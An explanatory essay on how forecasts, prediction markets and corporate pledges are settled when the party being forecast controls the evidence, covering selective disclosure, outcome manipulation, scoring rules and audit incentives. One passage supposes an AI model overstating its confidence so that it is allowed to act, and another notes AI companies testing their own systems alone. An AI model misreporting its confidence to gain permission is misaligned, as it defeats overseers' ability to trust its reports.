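# When the forecasted party controls the evidence that settles the forecast

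## How a forecast is settled, and where its subject can intervene

People make checkable claims about the future in several ways. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, members answer questions such as "Will this happen by 31 December?" with a probability. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if an event happens, and nothing otherwise. The price serves as a rough forecast. If a one-dollar contract trades at 55 cents, traders are treating the event as about 55% likely. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets in the United States. Its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) put trading on CFTC-registered exchanges at more than 25 billion dollars in 2025. Companies and governments also make public pledges, for example to halve emissions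 by 2030 or to test a product before release.

The *subject* of a forecast, the company or government it is about, often supplies the evidence on whether the forecast came true. For example, a carmaker publishes the delivery figure that traders have bet on, and a ministry publishes the statistics that voters use to judge whether it met its target. The subject can therefore influence the forecasters' scores, the traders' payouts and its own reputation without improving what the forecast was about.

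### The parts of a settlement

*Settlement* is the decision on whether a forecast came true. Suppose a manufacturer's workers had 200 accidents last year. In January, a forecasting platform asks whether the company will halve that number by the end of December. Only the company counts accidents at its plants.

The claim is that this year's accident total will be 100 or lower, and the deadline is 31 December. The *settlement rules* state in writing what counts as an accident, which sites are included, the deadline, and what evidence will be used. The *settlement source* is the document, dataset or body that decides the outcome, in this case the company's annual safety report, due in February. The judge, a member of the platform's staff, reads the report and enters "yes" or "no".

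If traders bet on the same claim, the roles stay the same and the exchange usually acts as judge. Blockchain-based markets use an *oracle*, a mechanism that reports the outcome to the market so that it can pay out. If the company announces the target itself, it fills most of the roles. It picks the claim and the deadline, writes any rules, publishes the report and, unless a journalist or campaigner checks, judges whether it met the target.

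Platforms put a lot of work into the rules for settling forecasts. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to define every term, name an authoritative source, think through edge cases, and provide a fallback in case the source stops publishing. Only Metaculus administrators decide how a question resolves. According to *Understanding Resolution Criteria*, some Polymarket markets accept only one named source, some rely on a consensus of credible news reporting, and some allow either. The subject's own statements can also count. In a market on whether the musician Kanye West would launch a crypto coin, posts on West's official accounts could confirm which coins qualified.

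In every arrangement, the judge consults the source instead of checking the event directly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the market settled "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it.

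In that case the source was an outsider, but in Kalshi's *TESLA* contract the source is the subject of the forecast. The contract pays one dollar if Tesla's deliveries in a given quarter exceed a stated number, and it lists Tesla as the only "Source Agency". It expires at the first 10 a.m. (US Eastern time) after Tesla releases its data, or one quarter after the quarter in question. Kalshi ignores any revision Tesla makes after expiration, though it may open a review before it pays. A trader who doubts Tesla's number therefore has no second source to cite under the contract, though this is not evidence that Tesla misstates its deliveries.

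### Four ways to intervene

Suppose the manufacturer will have 140 accidents this year if it does nothing special, and that it wants the question to settle "yes".

The subject can change the event itself. New guards on the presses, slower shifts or the closure of the most dangerous workshop would reduce actual accidents. Changing the event because a forecast, bet or target depends on it is called *outcome manipulation*, though it can be desirable, since a pledge is meant to make the company act. A bet, however, may lead someone to do something pointless or harmful to collect. In March 2026 CFTC staff warned that contracts which settle on the action of one person or a small group may carry a heightened risk of manipulation, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. By September the agency was promising closer scrutiny of contracts tied to a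 person's words or attendance, which that person can settle by choosing whether to speak or attend, as Randall (2026) reported in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*.

The forecasted party can define the terms. If the settlement rules refer to "accidents as reported by the company", the company may decide in October to count only injuries that keep a worker off the job for more than three days. Sixty cut hands and twisted ankles then drop out of the total, though nobody has lied and every figure in the report may be correct under the definition in its footnote.

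The company also counts the injuries. Even when the definition is fixed, someone has to notice each injury and write it down. Supervisors whose bonuses depend on accident-free months may talk workers out of filing a form, and a badly run logging system may lose forms. Readers of the report cannot tell whether injuries went unrecorded because of pressure, sloppiness or fraud.

The company also chooses when, or whether, to publish. With an honest count of 140 in hand, it can withhold the report until the judge has had to decide. It can release only the results of its two best plants, which is *selective disclosure*. It can issue a flattering provisional figure and correct it after settlement. The effect of silence depends on the rules. If they require positive proof of the halving, silence means "no", as it did for the missile. If the question is whether the company will *report a miss*, silence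 also means "no", but here that outcome favors the company. Kalshi has amended its general rules so that, when missing data leave an outcome undetermined, it sets a fair division of the payout between the two sides. Under a rule like that, a subject's silence can turn a losing position into a partial refund.

| What the company does | Accidents that happen | Figure in the report | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
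| Nothing special | 140 | 140 | No |
| Makes the plants safer | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Narrows the definition | 140 | 80 | Yes |
| Undercounts | 140 | 95 | Yes |
| Withholds the report | 140 | None | Depends on the rules |

Only making the plants safer changes how many people get hurt. A judge who sees only the report cannot tell a year with 95 accidents from a year with 140 accidents of which only 95 were logged.

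### Insiders, self-influencing forecasts and price manipulation

Three other problems resemble this one closely enough that discussions of prediction markets often run them together.

Insiders have only an information advantage. A safety manager at the manufacturer who sees the accident log in November has a good idea of how the question will settle, and could trade on it without changing any entries. In April 2026 the CFTC charged a US service member with insider trading, alleging that the trader used confidential information about a military operation to bet on contracts related to Nicolás Maduro. Exchanges try to prevent this by barring insiders from trading. Robinhood's *Tesla deliveries in Q1 2026* market, for instance, bars employees of the settlement source. A ban like this stops the safety manager from profiting, but it doesn't change who controls the log.

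Knowledge and control tend to come together, though. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, point out that economists usually assume traders may know more than others but cannot affect the outcome, while in practice a trader's edge sometimes comes from the power to affect it. In their model, two people may trade in turn and then each cast a vote, and the contract pays according to the average vote. A first trader who has pushed the price above one half does best to vote "yes", whatever the second trader does and whatever the first privately believes. If the second trader is likely enough to take part, the first sets the price at a value fixed in advance by the scoring formula (0.75 or 0.25 in one version). That price lets both traders profit, but onlookers who read it as a forecast learn little from it.

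The CFTC's June 2026 proposal covers contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and unlawful acts, and it treats manipulation, weak settlement criteria and the misuse of confidential information as separate concerns. The agency approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Contracts on car deliveries or factory accidents fall outside the listed activities, but exchanges must still avoid contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. The proposal also asks for settlement criteria that are "publicly verifiable". That wording leaves a gap, because anyone can verify that the manufacturer published the number 95 without verifying that 95 people had accidents.

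Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and the jam never forms. Election forecasts can affect turnout, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes. Researchers call this performative prediction, and it can make forecasts self-fulfilling or self-defeating. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought it made all economic forecasting invalid. Later scholars replied that a forecast can still be correct. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts their argument that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

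For example, suppose the manufacturer's managers relax when forecasters are optimistic, so that a published probability $p$ of halving accidents makes the real probability $0.8 - 0.4p$. A forecast of 90% then produces a real chance of 44%, so it is much too high, while a forecast of about 57% produces a real chance of about 57%. Nobody has tampered with the evidence, and an accurate count would settle the question correctly. This overlaps somewhat with outcome manipulation, since a manager who improves safety *because* of a pessimistic forecast is both reacting to the forecast and changing the outcome.

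Manipulating a market's price does not directly change the outcome. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, report that politicians have often bet on themselves in the hope of looking like winners, and test how well such tactics work. In 817 markets on the platform Manifold, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it unchanged. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly within the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with an equivalent market on another platform, were harder to manipulate. So a wealthy supporter of the manufacturer could make a halving look likelier than it is for weeks, but the contents of the safety report would still settle the question. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the possibility that somebody might push an election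 market's price to sway the voters who see it, which could change the outcome.

A good way to sort the cases is to imagine that an outsider honestly recounts the accidents under the original definition. The recount would match the company's report in cases of insider trading, a self-influencing forecast or a manipulated price, and also if the plants had become safer. It would differ from the report if the company had narrowed the definition or undercounted, and it would supply the missing figure if the company had published nothing.

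### Why forecasters accept self-reports

There are still strong practical reasons to settle a question on a *self-report*, a statement by the subject about its own conduct or results. The subject often knows the most. The manufacturer, for example, has the medical room, the shift records and the foremen. A subject's own figures also take little time to use. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle, and recommends numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly. An annual company report meets these criteria far better than an investigation does.

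Some facts are also known first-hand only to the subject of the forecast. Question writers can accept more sources, as Kalshi did in a contract that lists Tesla, its chief executive Elon Musk and 16 news organisations. This helps if reporters can find out the facts independently, but not if they can get the number only from the company's press office. Whether a reader should believe the company then depends on what it could gain or lose by lying, which economists have studied in some detail.

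### What a wrong settlement does to a score

Forecasters keep score so that others can tell who is worth listening to. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the most familiar method for rain forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question the modern *Brier score* is

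$$B = (f - o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. (Brier summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

Suppose a sceptic gives the manufacturer a 20% chance of halving its accidents and an optimist gives it 70%. The manufacturer then has 140 accidents, which is too many to count as halving, so the true outcome is 0. The sceptic should score $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the optimist $0.7^2 = 0.49$. But the company logs only 95 accidents, so the question settles "yes". The sceptic now scores $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ and the optimist $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$, which gives the more accurate forecaster the worse score.

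Forecasters who see this coming will adapt. A forecaster might think that a real halving has a 30% chance but that the company has a 70% chance of *reporting* one. Stating 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.37, while stating 70% gives a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.21. The scoring rule still rewards honesty, but about what the company will report. A reader who takes the published 70% as a statement about workplace safety will be badly misled, even though every forecaster was honest.

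### What kinds of evidence bear on the problem

The evidence on how much this matters outside an invented factory is uneven. Economists can work out what a self-interested subject would publish and what an alert reader should infer from silence, but only for people who reason as the models assume. Laboratory and field experiments test whether real people reason that way and can isolate causes, though usually with smaller stakes than a large company faces. Where outside measurements exist, researchers can compare them with company accounts or official statistics and measure the gap. Because these measurements exist for only some subjects, the gaps they reveal may not be typical.

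Follow-ups of corporate climate targets and of AI companies' safety pledges show what happens when a deadline arrives, including how often nobody publishes a result. They reveal less about motive, since a missing report may reflect embarrassment or neglect. AI companies' forecasts about their own systems pose a further problem, because the company may run the only test. Disputed market settlements come with written rules and money at stake, which make it possible to trace exactly where a settlement went wrong. Uncontested settlements leave no similar record, so the disputes can't show how often settlements fail. The remedies are *independent verification* (a check by someone whom the subject does not choose, pay or direct, and who can see the underlying evidence) and more careful question writing. The useful evidence on both is what happened when people tried them, and what they cost.

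## What economic theory predicts when the subject supplies the evidence

### Forecasters learn to predict the report

A forecaster who distrusts the manufacturer's safety report can still forecast what it will contain. Three probabilities describe the task. Let $p$ be the probability that the event really happens, in this case that accidents halve. Let $a$ be the probability that the company reports a halving when there was none, and let $b$ be the probability that it fails to report a halving that did occur. (Lost forms can produce that second error. So can a company that hides a good year to avoid a harder target next time.) A "yes" report follows either a real success or a failure that the company passes off as a success, so its probability is

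$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

Suppose $p = 0.4$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. Then $q = 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54$, so a "yes" report is more likely than not, even though the probability of a real halving is only 40%. In every hundred reports, 54 are expected to be "yes", and 36 of those follow a real halving, so the event is only two-thirds likely after a "yes". A "no" is more reliable here, because only 4 of the 46 expected "no" reports follow a real halving.

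The Brier score again favours forecasting the report over the event. If the question settles "yes" with probability $q$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected score of

$$q(1-q) + (f-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when $f = q$. A forecaster who states 0.4, the real chance of a halving, expects a score of 0.268. One who states 0.54 expects 0.248, which is better. If an honest outsider had counted the accidents, the order would be the other way round, with 0.240 for the forecast of 0.4 and 0.260 for the forecast of 0.54.

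Statisticians call a scoring rule like Brier's *proper* because it rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs about whatever settles the question. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) notes that errors in the observations used to check forecasts can make the wrong forecast rank first. A faulty instrument's errors may be random, but errors in the evidence a company supplies are more likely to favor the company.

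Even a long record can't expose the problem, because different combinations of $p$, $a$ and $b$ give the same $q$. Suppose three companies each face the same question many times.

| Company | Real chance of success | False "yes" after a failure ($a$) | Unreported success ($b$) | "Yes" reports | Chance that a "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 54% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| The example above | 40% | 30% | 10% | 54% | 67% |
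| Mostly bluffing | 8% | 50% | 0% | 54% | 15% |

A forecaster who says 54% every time will have the same excellent record on all three companies. Settling more questions doesn't help tell the companies apart, because each one only adds another report. Somebody has to count accidents independently, at least for a sample.

The records used to settle a forecast are sometimes corrected years later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) mention in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many data repositories no longer show the original values. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the profit Enron would announce could be marked wrong if scored against the revised figures.

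If somebody knows the error rates, it is possible to repair the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do so with any proper rule. Write $B_1$ for the Brier score a forecast would get if the event happened and $B_0$ for the score it would get if not. The corrected scores are

$$\text{after a "yes":}\quad \frac{(1-a)B_1 - bB_0}{1-a-b}, \qquad \text{after a "no":}\quad \frac{(1-b)B_0 - aB_1}{1-a-b}.$$

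The subtraction removes, on average, the credit or blame that comes from false reports. In the running example, the forecaster who said 0.4 gets 0.393 after a "yes" and 0.060 after a "no". Weighted by how often each report occurs, these scores average 0.240, the same as under an honest count. The average for the forecaster who said 0.54 returns to 0.260.

This repair has two limits. First, corrected scores vary more from question to question, and the variation grows without bound as $a + b$ approaches 1, where the report is unrelated to the event. A company that announces success 70% of the time whatever happens has $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, so the formula divides by zero. The second and more serious limit is that someone has to know $a$ and $b$. Liu and Chen can estimate them from how often several independent reporters agree, together with one outside fact about how common the event is,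 but when a manufacturer keeps the only accident log, there are no other reports to compare.

### What silence should mean, and why it often means less

The formula treats silence and an honest "no" the same way. Economists have studied silence separately, and they began with an optimistic result. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each showed that under certain conditions a company gains nothing by withholding bad news, because its audience will assume the worst.

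The argument assumes that the company may withhold its result but may not publish a false one, perhaps because the law punishes lies but allows silence. Suppose the result is a safety score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Everyone knows the company has a score, and the company always wants people to think it is high.

At first the audience might assume that a silent company has an average score, 0.5. Every company with a score above 0.5 would then publish. That leaves only scores between 0 and 0.5 among the silent companies, so an alert audience lowers its estimate to 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 then publish too, and the estimate falls to 0.125. This repeats until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked reliably, selective disclosure would hardly matter, and a platform could safely settle every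 missing report as a failure.

Dye (1985) pointed out that disclosure can stall when the audience doesn't know whether the company has a result. The manufacturer may not have finished its survey, or may never have started one. Companies with bad scores can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no scores.

To see how much they can hide, let $\lambda$ be the probability that a company has a result. It will publish any score above some threshold $t$ and hide the rest. At the threshold it must be indifferent, so $t$ has to equal the audience's estimate of a silent company:

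$$t = \frac{(1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \lambda t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-\lambda) + \lambda t}.$$

The denominator counts the silent companies. A share $1-\lambda$ have no result, and the audience's best guess for them is the overall average of one half. A share $\lambda t$ have a result below $t$, and those results average $t/2$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\lambda}}{1+\sqrt{1-\lambda}}.$$

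| Chance that a company has a result | It hides every score below | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When only half of companies have a result, most silent companies have nothing to disclose, so a company with a score of 0.4 benefits from staying silent. When 90% have a result, the audience is right to suspect any silent company, yet a company with a score of 0.2 still does better by saying nothing. The share of *all* companies that hide a result barely changes between those two rows (21% and 22%), because middling results become harder to hide but more companies have a result to hide.

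The published results are also misleading as a group. At 50%, the published scores range from 0.41 to 1 and average 0.71, while the true average is 0.5. Someone who reads every published safety score and checks that each is correct will still greatly overestimate average safety.

In this model, the best way to make silence informative is to establish that a result exists. If a law requires the manufacturer to complete its count by 31 January, $\lambda$ is close to 1 and a missing report in February looks bad. If the company only says that it "plans to evaluate" its safety, the audience can infer much less. Unravelling also depends on cheap publication and on an audience that draws harsh conclusions from silence. Laboratory experiments can test whether audiences draw such conclusions.

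### When the forecaster controls the outcome

A company can change its accident total as well as choose what to say about it, though the discussion so far has treated the total as fixed. Ordinary scoring rules can encourage a forecaster who can change the total to do so in unhelpful ways.

For an event with probability $q$, the best possible expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 for a coin flip but only 0.09 for an event with a 10% or a 90% chance. A forecaster who can influence the event therefore gains by making it more predictable, whether the predictable outcome is good or bad. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves a version of this for experts who can influence the event only through their forecasts. It shows that strictly proper rules fail to deter these experts from influencing the outcome, but it also constructs, in a model with audits, a simple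 class of rules that does deter them.

In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) study a software worker who tells a manager how long a task should take. The manager forecasts a completion date, and the worker then decides how hard to work. Suppose the task will take between 8 and 12 days with best effort. An honest forecast of 10 days will usually be off by a day or two. If the manager instead forecasts 12 days and the worker slows down to finish on day 12, the forecast will be exactly right every time. A rule that rewards only accuracy therefore gives the worker a reason to work slowly.

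The remedy is a score that rewards accuracy and always falls as the task takes longer. One such rule, for completion time $x$ and forecast $\hat{x}$ in a task that can't exceed 20 days, is

$$-40x + 2x\hat{x} - \hat{x}^2.$$

The pair score −300 if they forecast 10 days and finish in 10, but −336 if they forecast 12 and stretch the work to 12. For a given completion time, the honest forecast still scores best, and slowing down never improves the score. Bacon and colleagues characterise all the rules with these properties. These rules also remove the incentive for worker and manager to collude.

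Their model assumes that the worker can hide that a task is finished but can't claim to have finished one that isn't. The rule rewards early completion, so a worker who could make that false claim would have an incentive to do so. The manufacturer writes its own accident log, so it can make the kind of false claim that the model rules out.

Subjects also make forecasts to get something other than a good score. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses cases where the forecaster benefits both from a report's accuracy and from what the report authorises. One example is an AI model that states its confidence in an answer and gets permission to act if that confidence is high enough. To separate good candidates from bad ones, the approver has to make approval depend nonlinearly on the report, for example by using a cut-off. Under any such rule, the report that most benefits the forecaster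 differs from the honest one.

The distortion is predictable, however. Suppose a regulator will approve a new metal press if the manufacturer states at least a 70% chance of an accident-free year, and later charges the manufacturer one million dollars times its Brier score. Overstating the chance by $d$ costs the manufacturer an expected $d^2$ million dollars. If approval is worth 40,000 dollars, the manufacturer will overstate by up to 0.2, so one that believes the chance is 50% will state 70%. A regulator who knows this can set the bar at 90%, and the manufacturers that clear it will be those that believe the chance is 70% or more. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* says that an approver who sets the bar correctly screens exactly as if reports were truthful. But the Brier charge restrains the manufacturer only if somebody else records whether there was an accident.

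### Betting on an outcome one can change

A prediction market can also give some participants a reason to work against the outcome being forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, give what they believe is the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation in these markets. In their model, employees bet on whether their company will finish a project on time. They start with different opinions, and each can spend effort to raise or lower the chance of success. Employees who have bet on success help the project, and those who have bet against it hinder it.

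The optimistic and pessimistic traders' efforts partly cancel, and the effort that cancels is wasted. If the two are equally cautious, the remaining push is towards even odds. The optimist pushes harder when the price implies that success is unlikely, and the pessimist pushes harder when it implies that success is likely. This happens because the same effort moves a probability further when it is near 50%. An effort that lifts a 50% chance to 60% lifts a 10% chance only to about 14%. When success looks unlikely, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50%, so the optimist expects a larger return on the same effort. The push never carries the price past 50%, so it weakens the original information without reversing it.

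Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the price still works as a probability, but of an event that the market has altered. They warn that this result depends on the attitude to risk they assumed, and they left it to others to measure how large the effect is in practice. They also assumed that every trader has the same power over the outcome. But a manufacturer that bets on its own accident count faces opponents who can't enter its plants, so they could do little to offset its efforts.

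If the people who decide the outcome can profit together, they may have no reason to oppose each other. Chakraborty and Das (2016), in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, return to their game of two traders who also vote on the outcome, and find that it can end in a collusive equilibrium or an informative one. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

The collusive equilibrium produces the fixed prices described earlier. Under a quadratic scoring formula, a close relative of the Brier score, the first player moves the price from 0.50 to 0.75, the second moves it to 1, and both vote "yes". Together they take the largest profit available from whoever funds the market, and the first player gets 75% of it. The first player stops at 0.75 because a higher price would tempt the second to defect. At 0.90, for example, the second player would earn 0.01 by moving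 the price to 1 and voting "yes", but 0.16 by moving it to 0.50 and voting "no", which would make the average vote one half. At 0.75, the second player earns the same either way. Once the first player has moved, neither player's private information about the question affects the second player's trade or vote.

In the informative equilibrium, the second player will probably stay out of the market and vote honestly. The first player then has to predict an honest vote, so the price reflects a real expectation, and an observer can usually work out the first player's private information from the price. But the conditions for this equilibrium rarely hold. In one worked case with the quadratic formula, the second player must stay out more than 95% of the time. In two cases with a logarithmic formula, the figures are 83% and 96%. These results are discouraging, but they come from a game in which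 each player controls half the outcome. Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives to manipulate where individuals have little influence.

The "vote" in this game can be an action, such as an engineer finishing a component on time, or a decision about how the market settles. Chakraborty and Das point to Augur, a blockchain-based platform where people called reporters vote on what happened. The reporters' consensus settles the market, and they are allowed to bet in it.

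A company that wants honest forecasts from its staff could try to make sabotage unprofitable. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) work out what that would cost. They require that no action that hurts the organisation running the forecast can raise a forecaster's expected reward. For example, an employee should not gain by delaying a product, nor a terrorist by carrying out an attack.

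Suppose a company wants 50 employees to forecast whether a product will ship on time, and each will think about the question only if they stand to gain 100 dollars. A standard design pays each forecaster for the improvement over the previous forecast. Most payments cancel out, so the company may need only 100 dollars in total, however many people take part. But an employee who arrives when the forecast already stands at 99% "on time" earns almost nothing by agreeing, and can earn a lot by forecasting a delay and then causing it.

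To remove that temptation, the company has to let every employee earn at least 100 dollars when an on-time release is virtually certain, so in the worst case it pays 5,000 dollars instead of 100. Shi and colleagues prove that, for any mechanism that meets their requirement, the worst-case payment grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. This "overpayment" result still holds when the forecasters' powers are limited and the organisation's interests are partly unknown, provided the forecasters can still do something that is certain to be harmful.

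Recent trading data suggest that people do respond to these incentives when the stakes are large enough. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays one dollar if the price of Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. Anyone with enough money can move that price for a few seconds. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each settlement. The jump was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was nearly even. In those windows, the price reversed about a quarter of its move within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

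In the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, bets whose market price had implied at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late trades went against them, compared with a normal rate of 1%. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in these windows over two months, mostly at the expense of small traders.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had only a sixth of its former effect. The pattern largely disappeared. The 921 suspected accounts made 7.4 million dollars in such windows in the 79 days before the change and 8,000 dollars in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the accounts were chosen for having profited, and large late trades would overturn some bets whatever the motive. But the late pushes also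 no longer won more often than chance would suggest, which is hard to explain by luck. The change raised the cost of a false signal relative to what it could earn, and whether a company's own report deserves belief depends on the same comparison of cost and gain.

### Why a self-report can still deserve belief

The case for self-reports doesn't need honest companies. It needs companies that expect to lose more than they gain by lying. Let $G$ be the gain from a false report, $K$ the cost of producing it (doctoring logs, keeping staff quiet), $F$ the penalty if an auditor exposes it, and $r$ the probability of an audit. Assume for now that an audit always detects a false report and also takes away the gain. A manufacturer that failed to halve its accidents, and reports success anyway, expects

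$$(1-r)G - rF - K.$$

An honest report of failure brings it zero. Lying is therefore a losing bet when

$$r > \frac{G-K}{G+F}.$$

Suppose a false "yes" is worth 10 million dollars in contracts and goodwill, costs 1 million to fabricate and carries a penalty of 50 million if exposed. The company will report honestly if the chance of an audit exceeds 9/60, or 15%. If it keeps the gain even after exposure, which might happen when settlement is final, the denominator is only the penalty, $F$, and the required rate rises to 18%.

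Rare audits can thus support a long series of self-reports, and auditing only the reports worth faking makes audits rarer still. Townsend (1979) studied a lender who can't see a borrower's profits without paying to inspect the books. In the best contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, because the borrower could gain by making that claim falsely. The manufacturer could gain only from a false "yes", so nobody needs to audit a "no". If the company halves its accidents in 40% of years and reports honestly, a 15% audit rate on "yes" reports means an audit in 6% of years. At 500,000 dollars per audit, that averages 30,000 dollars a year, compared with 500,000 for auditing every year.

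The penalty comes partly from legal liability and partly from loss of reputation. Liability also matters in the theory of silence, where unravelling depends on companies being unable to publish false results. To see the effect of reputation, suppose being believed is worth 2 million dollars a year to the manufacturer, which values each year at 90% of the one before. The future value of its credibility is then 18 million dollars. If the only penalty were a legal fine of 2 million dollars, auditors would have to check 75% of "yes" reports. With the loss of credibility added, they would have to check only 30%.

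All of this gets worse quickly when penalties are small. If the company keeps its gain after exposure and the penalty is below $G-K$, which is 9 million dollars here, even an audit every year won't deter it. The assumption behind unravelling also fails, because a company facing a small penalty can lie instead of staying silent. Reputation can't make up for small penalties if the company expects to be sold or go bankrupt soon, or if its customers never hear about the exposure. Bankruptcy also limits fines, because a company can't pay more than it has.

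Vague claims break a different assumption, that an audit can tell a false report from a true one. If an audit exposes a false report only with probability $d$, the required audit rate becomes

$$r > \frac{G-K}{d(G+F)}.$$

With the original penalty of 50 million dollars and $d = 0.5$, auditors must check 30% of "yes" reports. At $d = 0.1$ they would have to check 150%, which is impossible. The claim "We halved the number of injuries that required medical treatment" might have a $d$ close to 1, while "We made our plants substantially safer" might have one close to zero, since the company can defend it with almost any set of facts. A larger fine can't make a claim credible if no auditor could show it to be false. Neither can reputation, because customers who can't recognise a lie have no reason to stop believing the company.

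Audits can also lose funding because they work. If a 15% audit rate deters every lie, the auditors will find nothing year after year, and whoever pays them will be tempted to cut the budget. Once the company notices that the rate has dropped to 10%, lying will be worthwhile again, and its false reports will look just like the honest ones it filed before.

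## Experiments on silence, self-reporting and auditors paid by the audited

### Trusting silence too much

Unravelling depends on the audience assuming the worst when a company says nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people do this. In the game, a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The sender can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, and the sender earns more the higher it is. The computer assigned roles and partners at random and reshuffled them between rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

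In theory, every sender except one with a 1 has a reason to disclose, so receivers should guess 1 when a sender stays silent. In practice, senders disclosed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid depended on how high they expected receivers to guess after silence, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent.

Suppose receivers guess 2.5 when they see nothing. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then gain by hiding their number, and everyone else gains by disclosing. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high. Senders have no reason to change as long as receivers keep making this mistake.

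Receivers were too trusting when they did not regularly learn what the hidden numbers had been. When they learned this after each round, they became more suspicious of silence, and senders hid less.

Everyone in the game knew that the sender had a number, so silent senders couldn't pass for people with nothing to report, as they can in Dye's model. Receivers still gave them too much credit. Outside the laboratory, silent parties can usually claim they have nothing to report, and readers seldom learn what was withheld. Someone who notices that two plants are missing from a safety report, for example, seldom finds out how many accidents they had. But the stakes in the experiment were small, and an analyst who follows the same companies for years may learn what participants in a short session could not.

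### Distrusting good evidence

People can also be too suspicious. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied people who had to act on prices that somebody might have distorted. The manipulators could affect only the price, not the outcome. But the people relying on the price faced much the same problem as the reader of a company's report, because an interested party might have tampered with their evidence.

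The 168 participants, students at the University of Exeter, played in fourteen sessions of twelve. In each session a random draw made eight of them traders and four managers. One of three possible states of the world was true. Half the traders learned that they could rule out one of the false states, and the other half learned that they could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. The traders then had two minutes to trade three securities, each of which paid out only if its own state was true.

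The managers saw the prices and voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. Each manager earned 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state and lost 400 if it didn't, while the status quo always paid 100. A policy was therefore worth choosing only if a manager was more than 62.5% sure that it matched the true state.

In some randomly chosen rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who stood to earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In seven sessions, everyone knew whether a round had manipulators. In the other seven, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that each round had a 50% chance of including them.

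| | No manipulators, and everyone knows | No manipulators, but people suspect them | Manipulators, and everyone knows | Manipulators, and people suspect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the true state had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes for the policy with the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Average earnings from managers' votes | 312 | 237 | Below 100 | Below 100 |

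The second column shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices were as reliable as when everyone knew there were no manipulators, but managers followed them less often. Always backing the highest price would have earned them 374 units, so they gave up 37% of what was available. They couldn't know that these rounds had no manipulators, but even averaged over rounds with and without them, always following the price would have earned 242, well above the 100 from the status quo.

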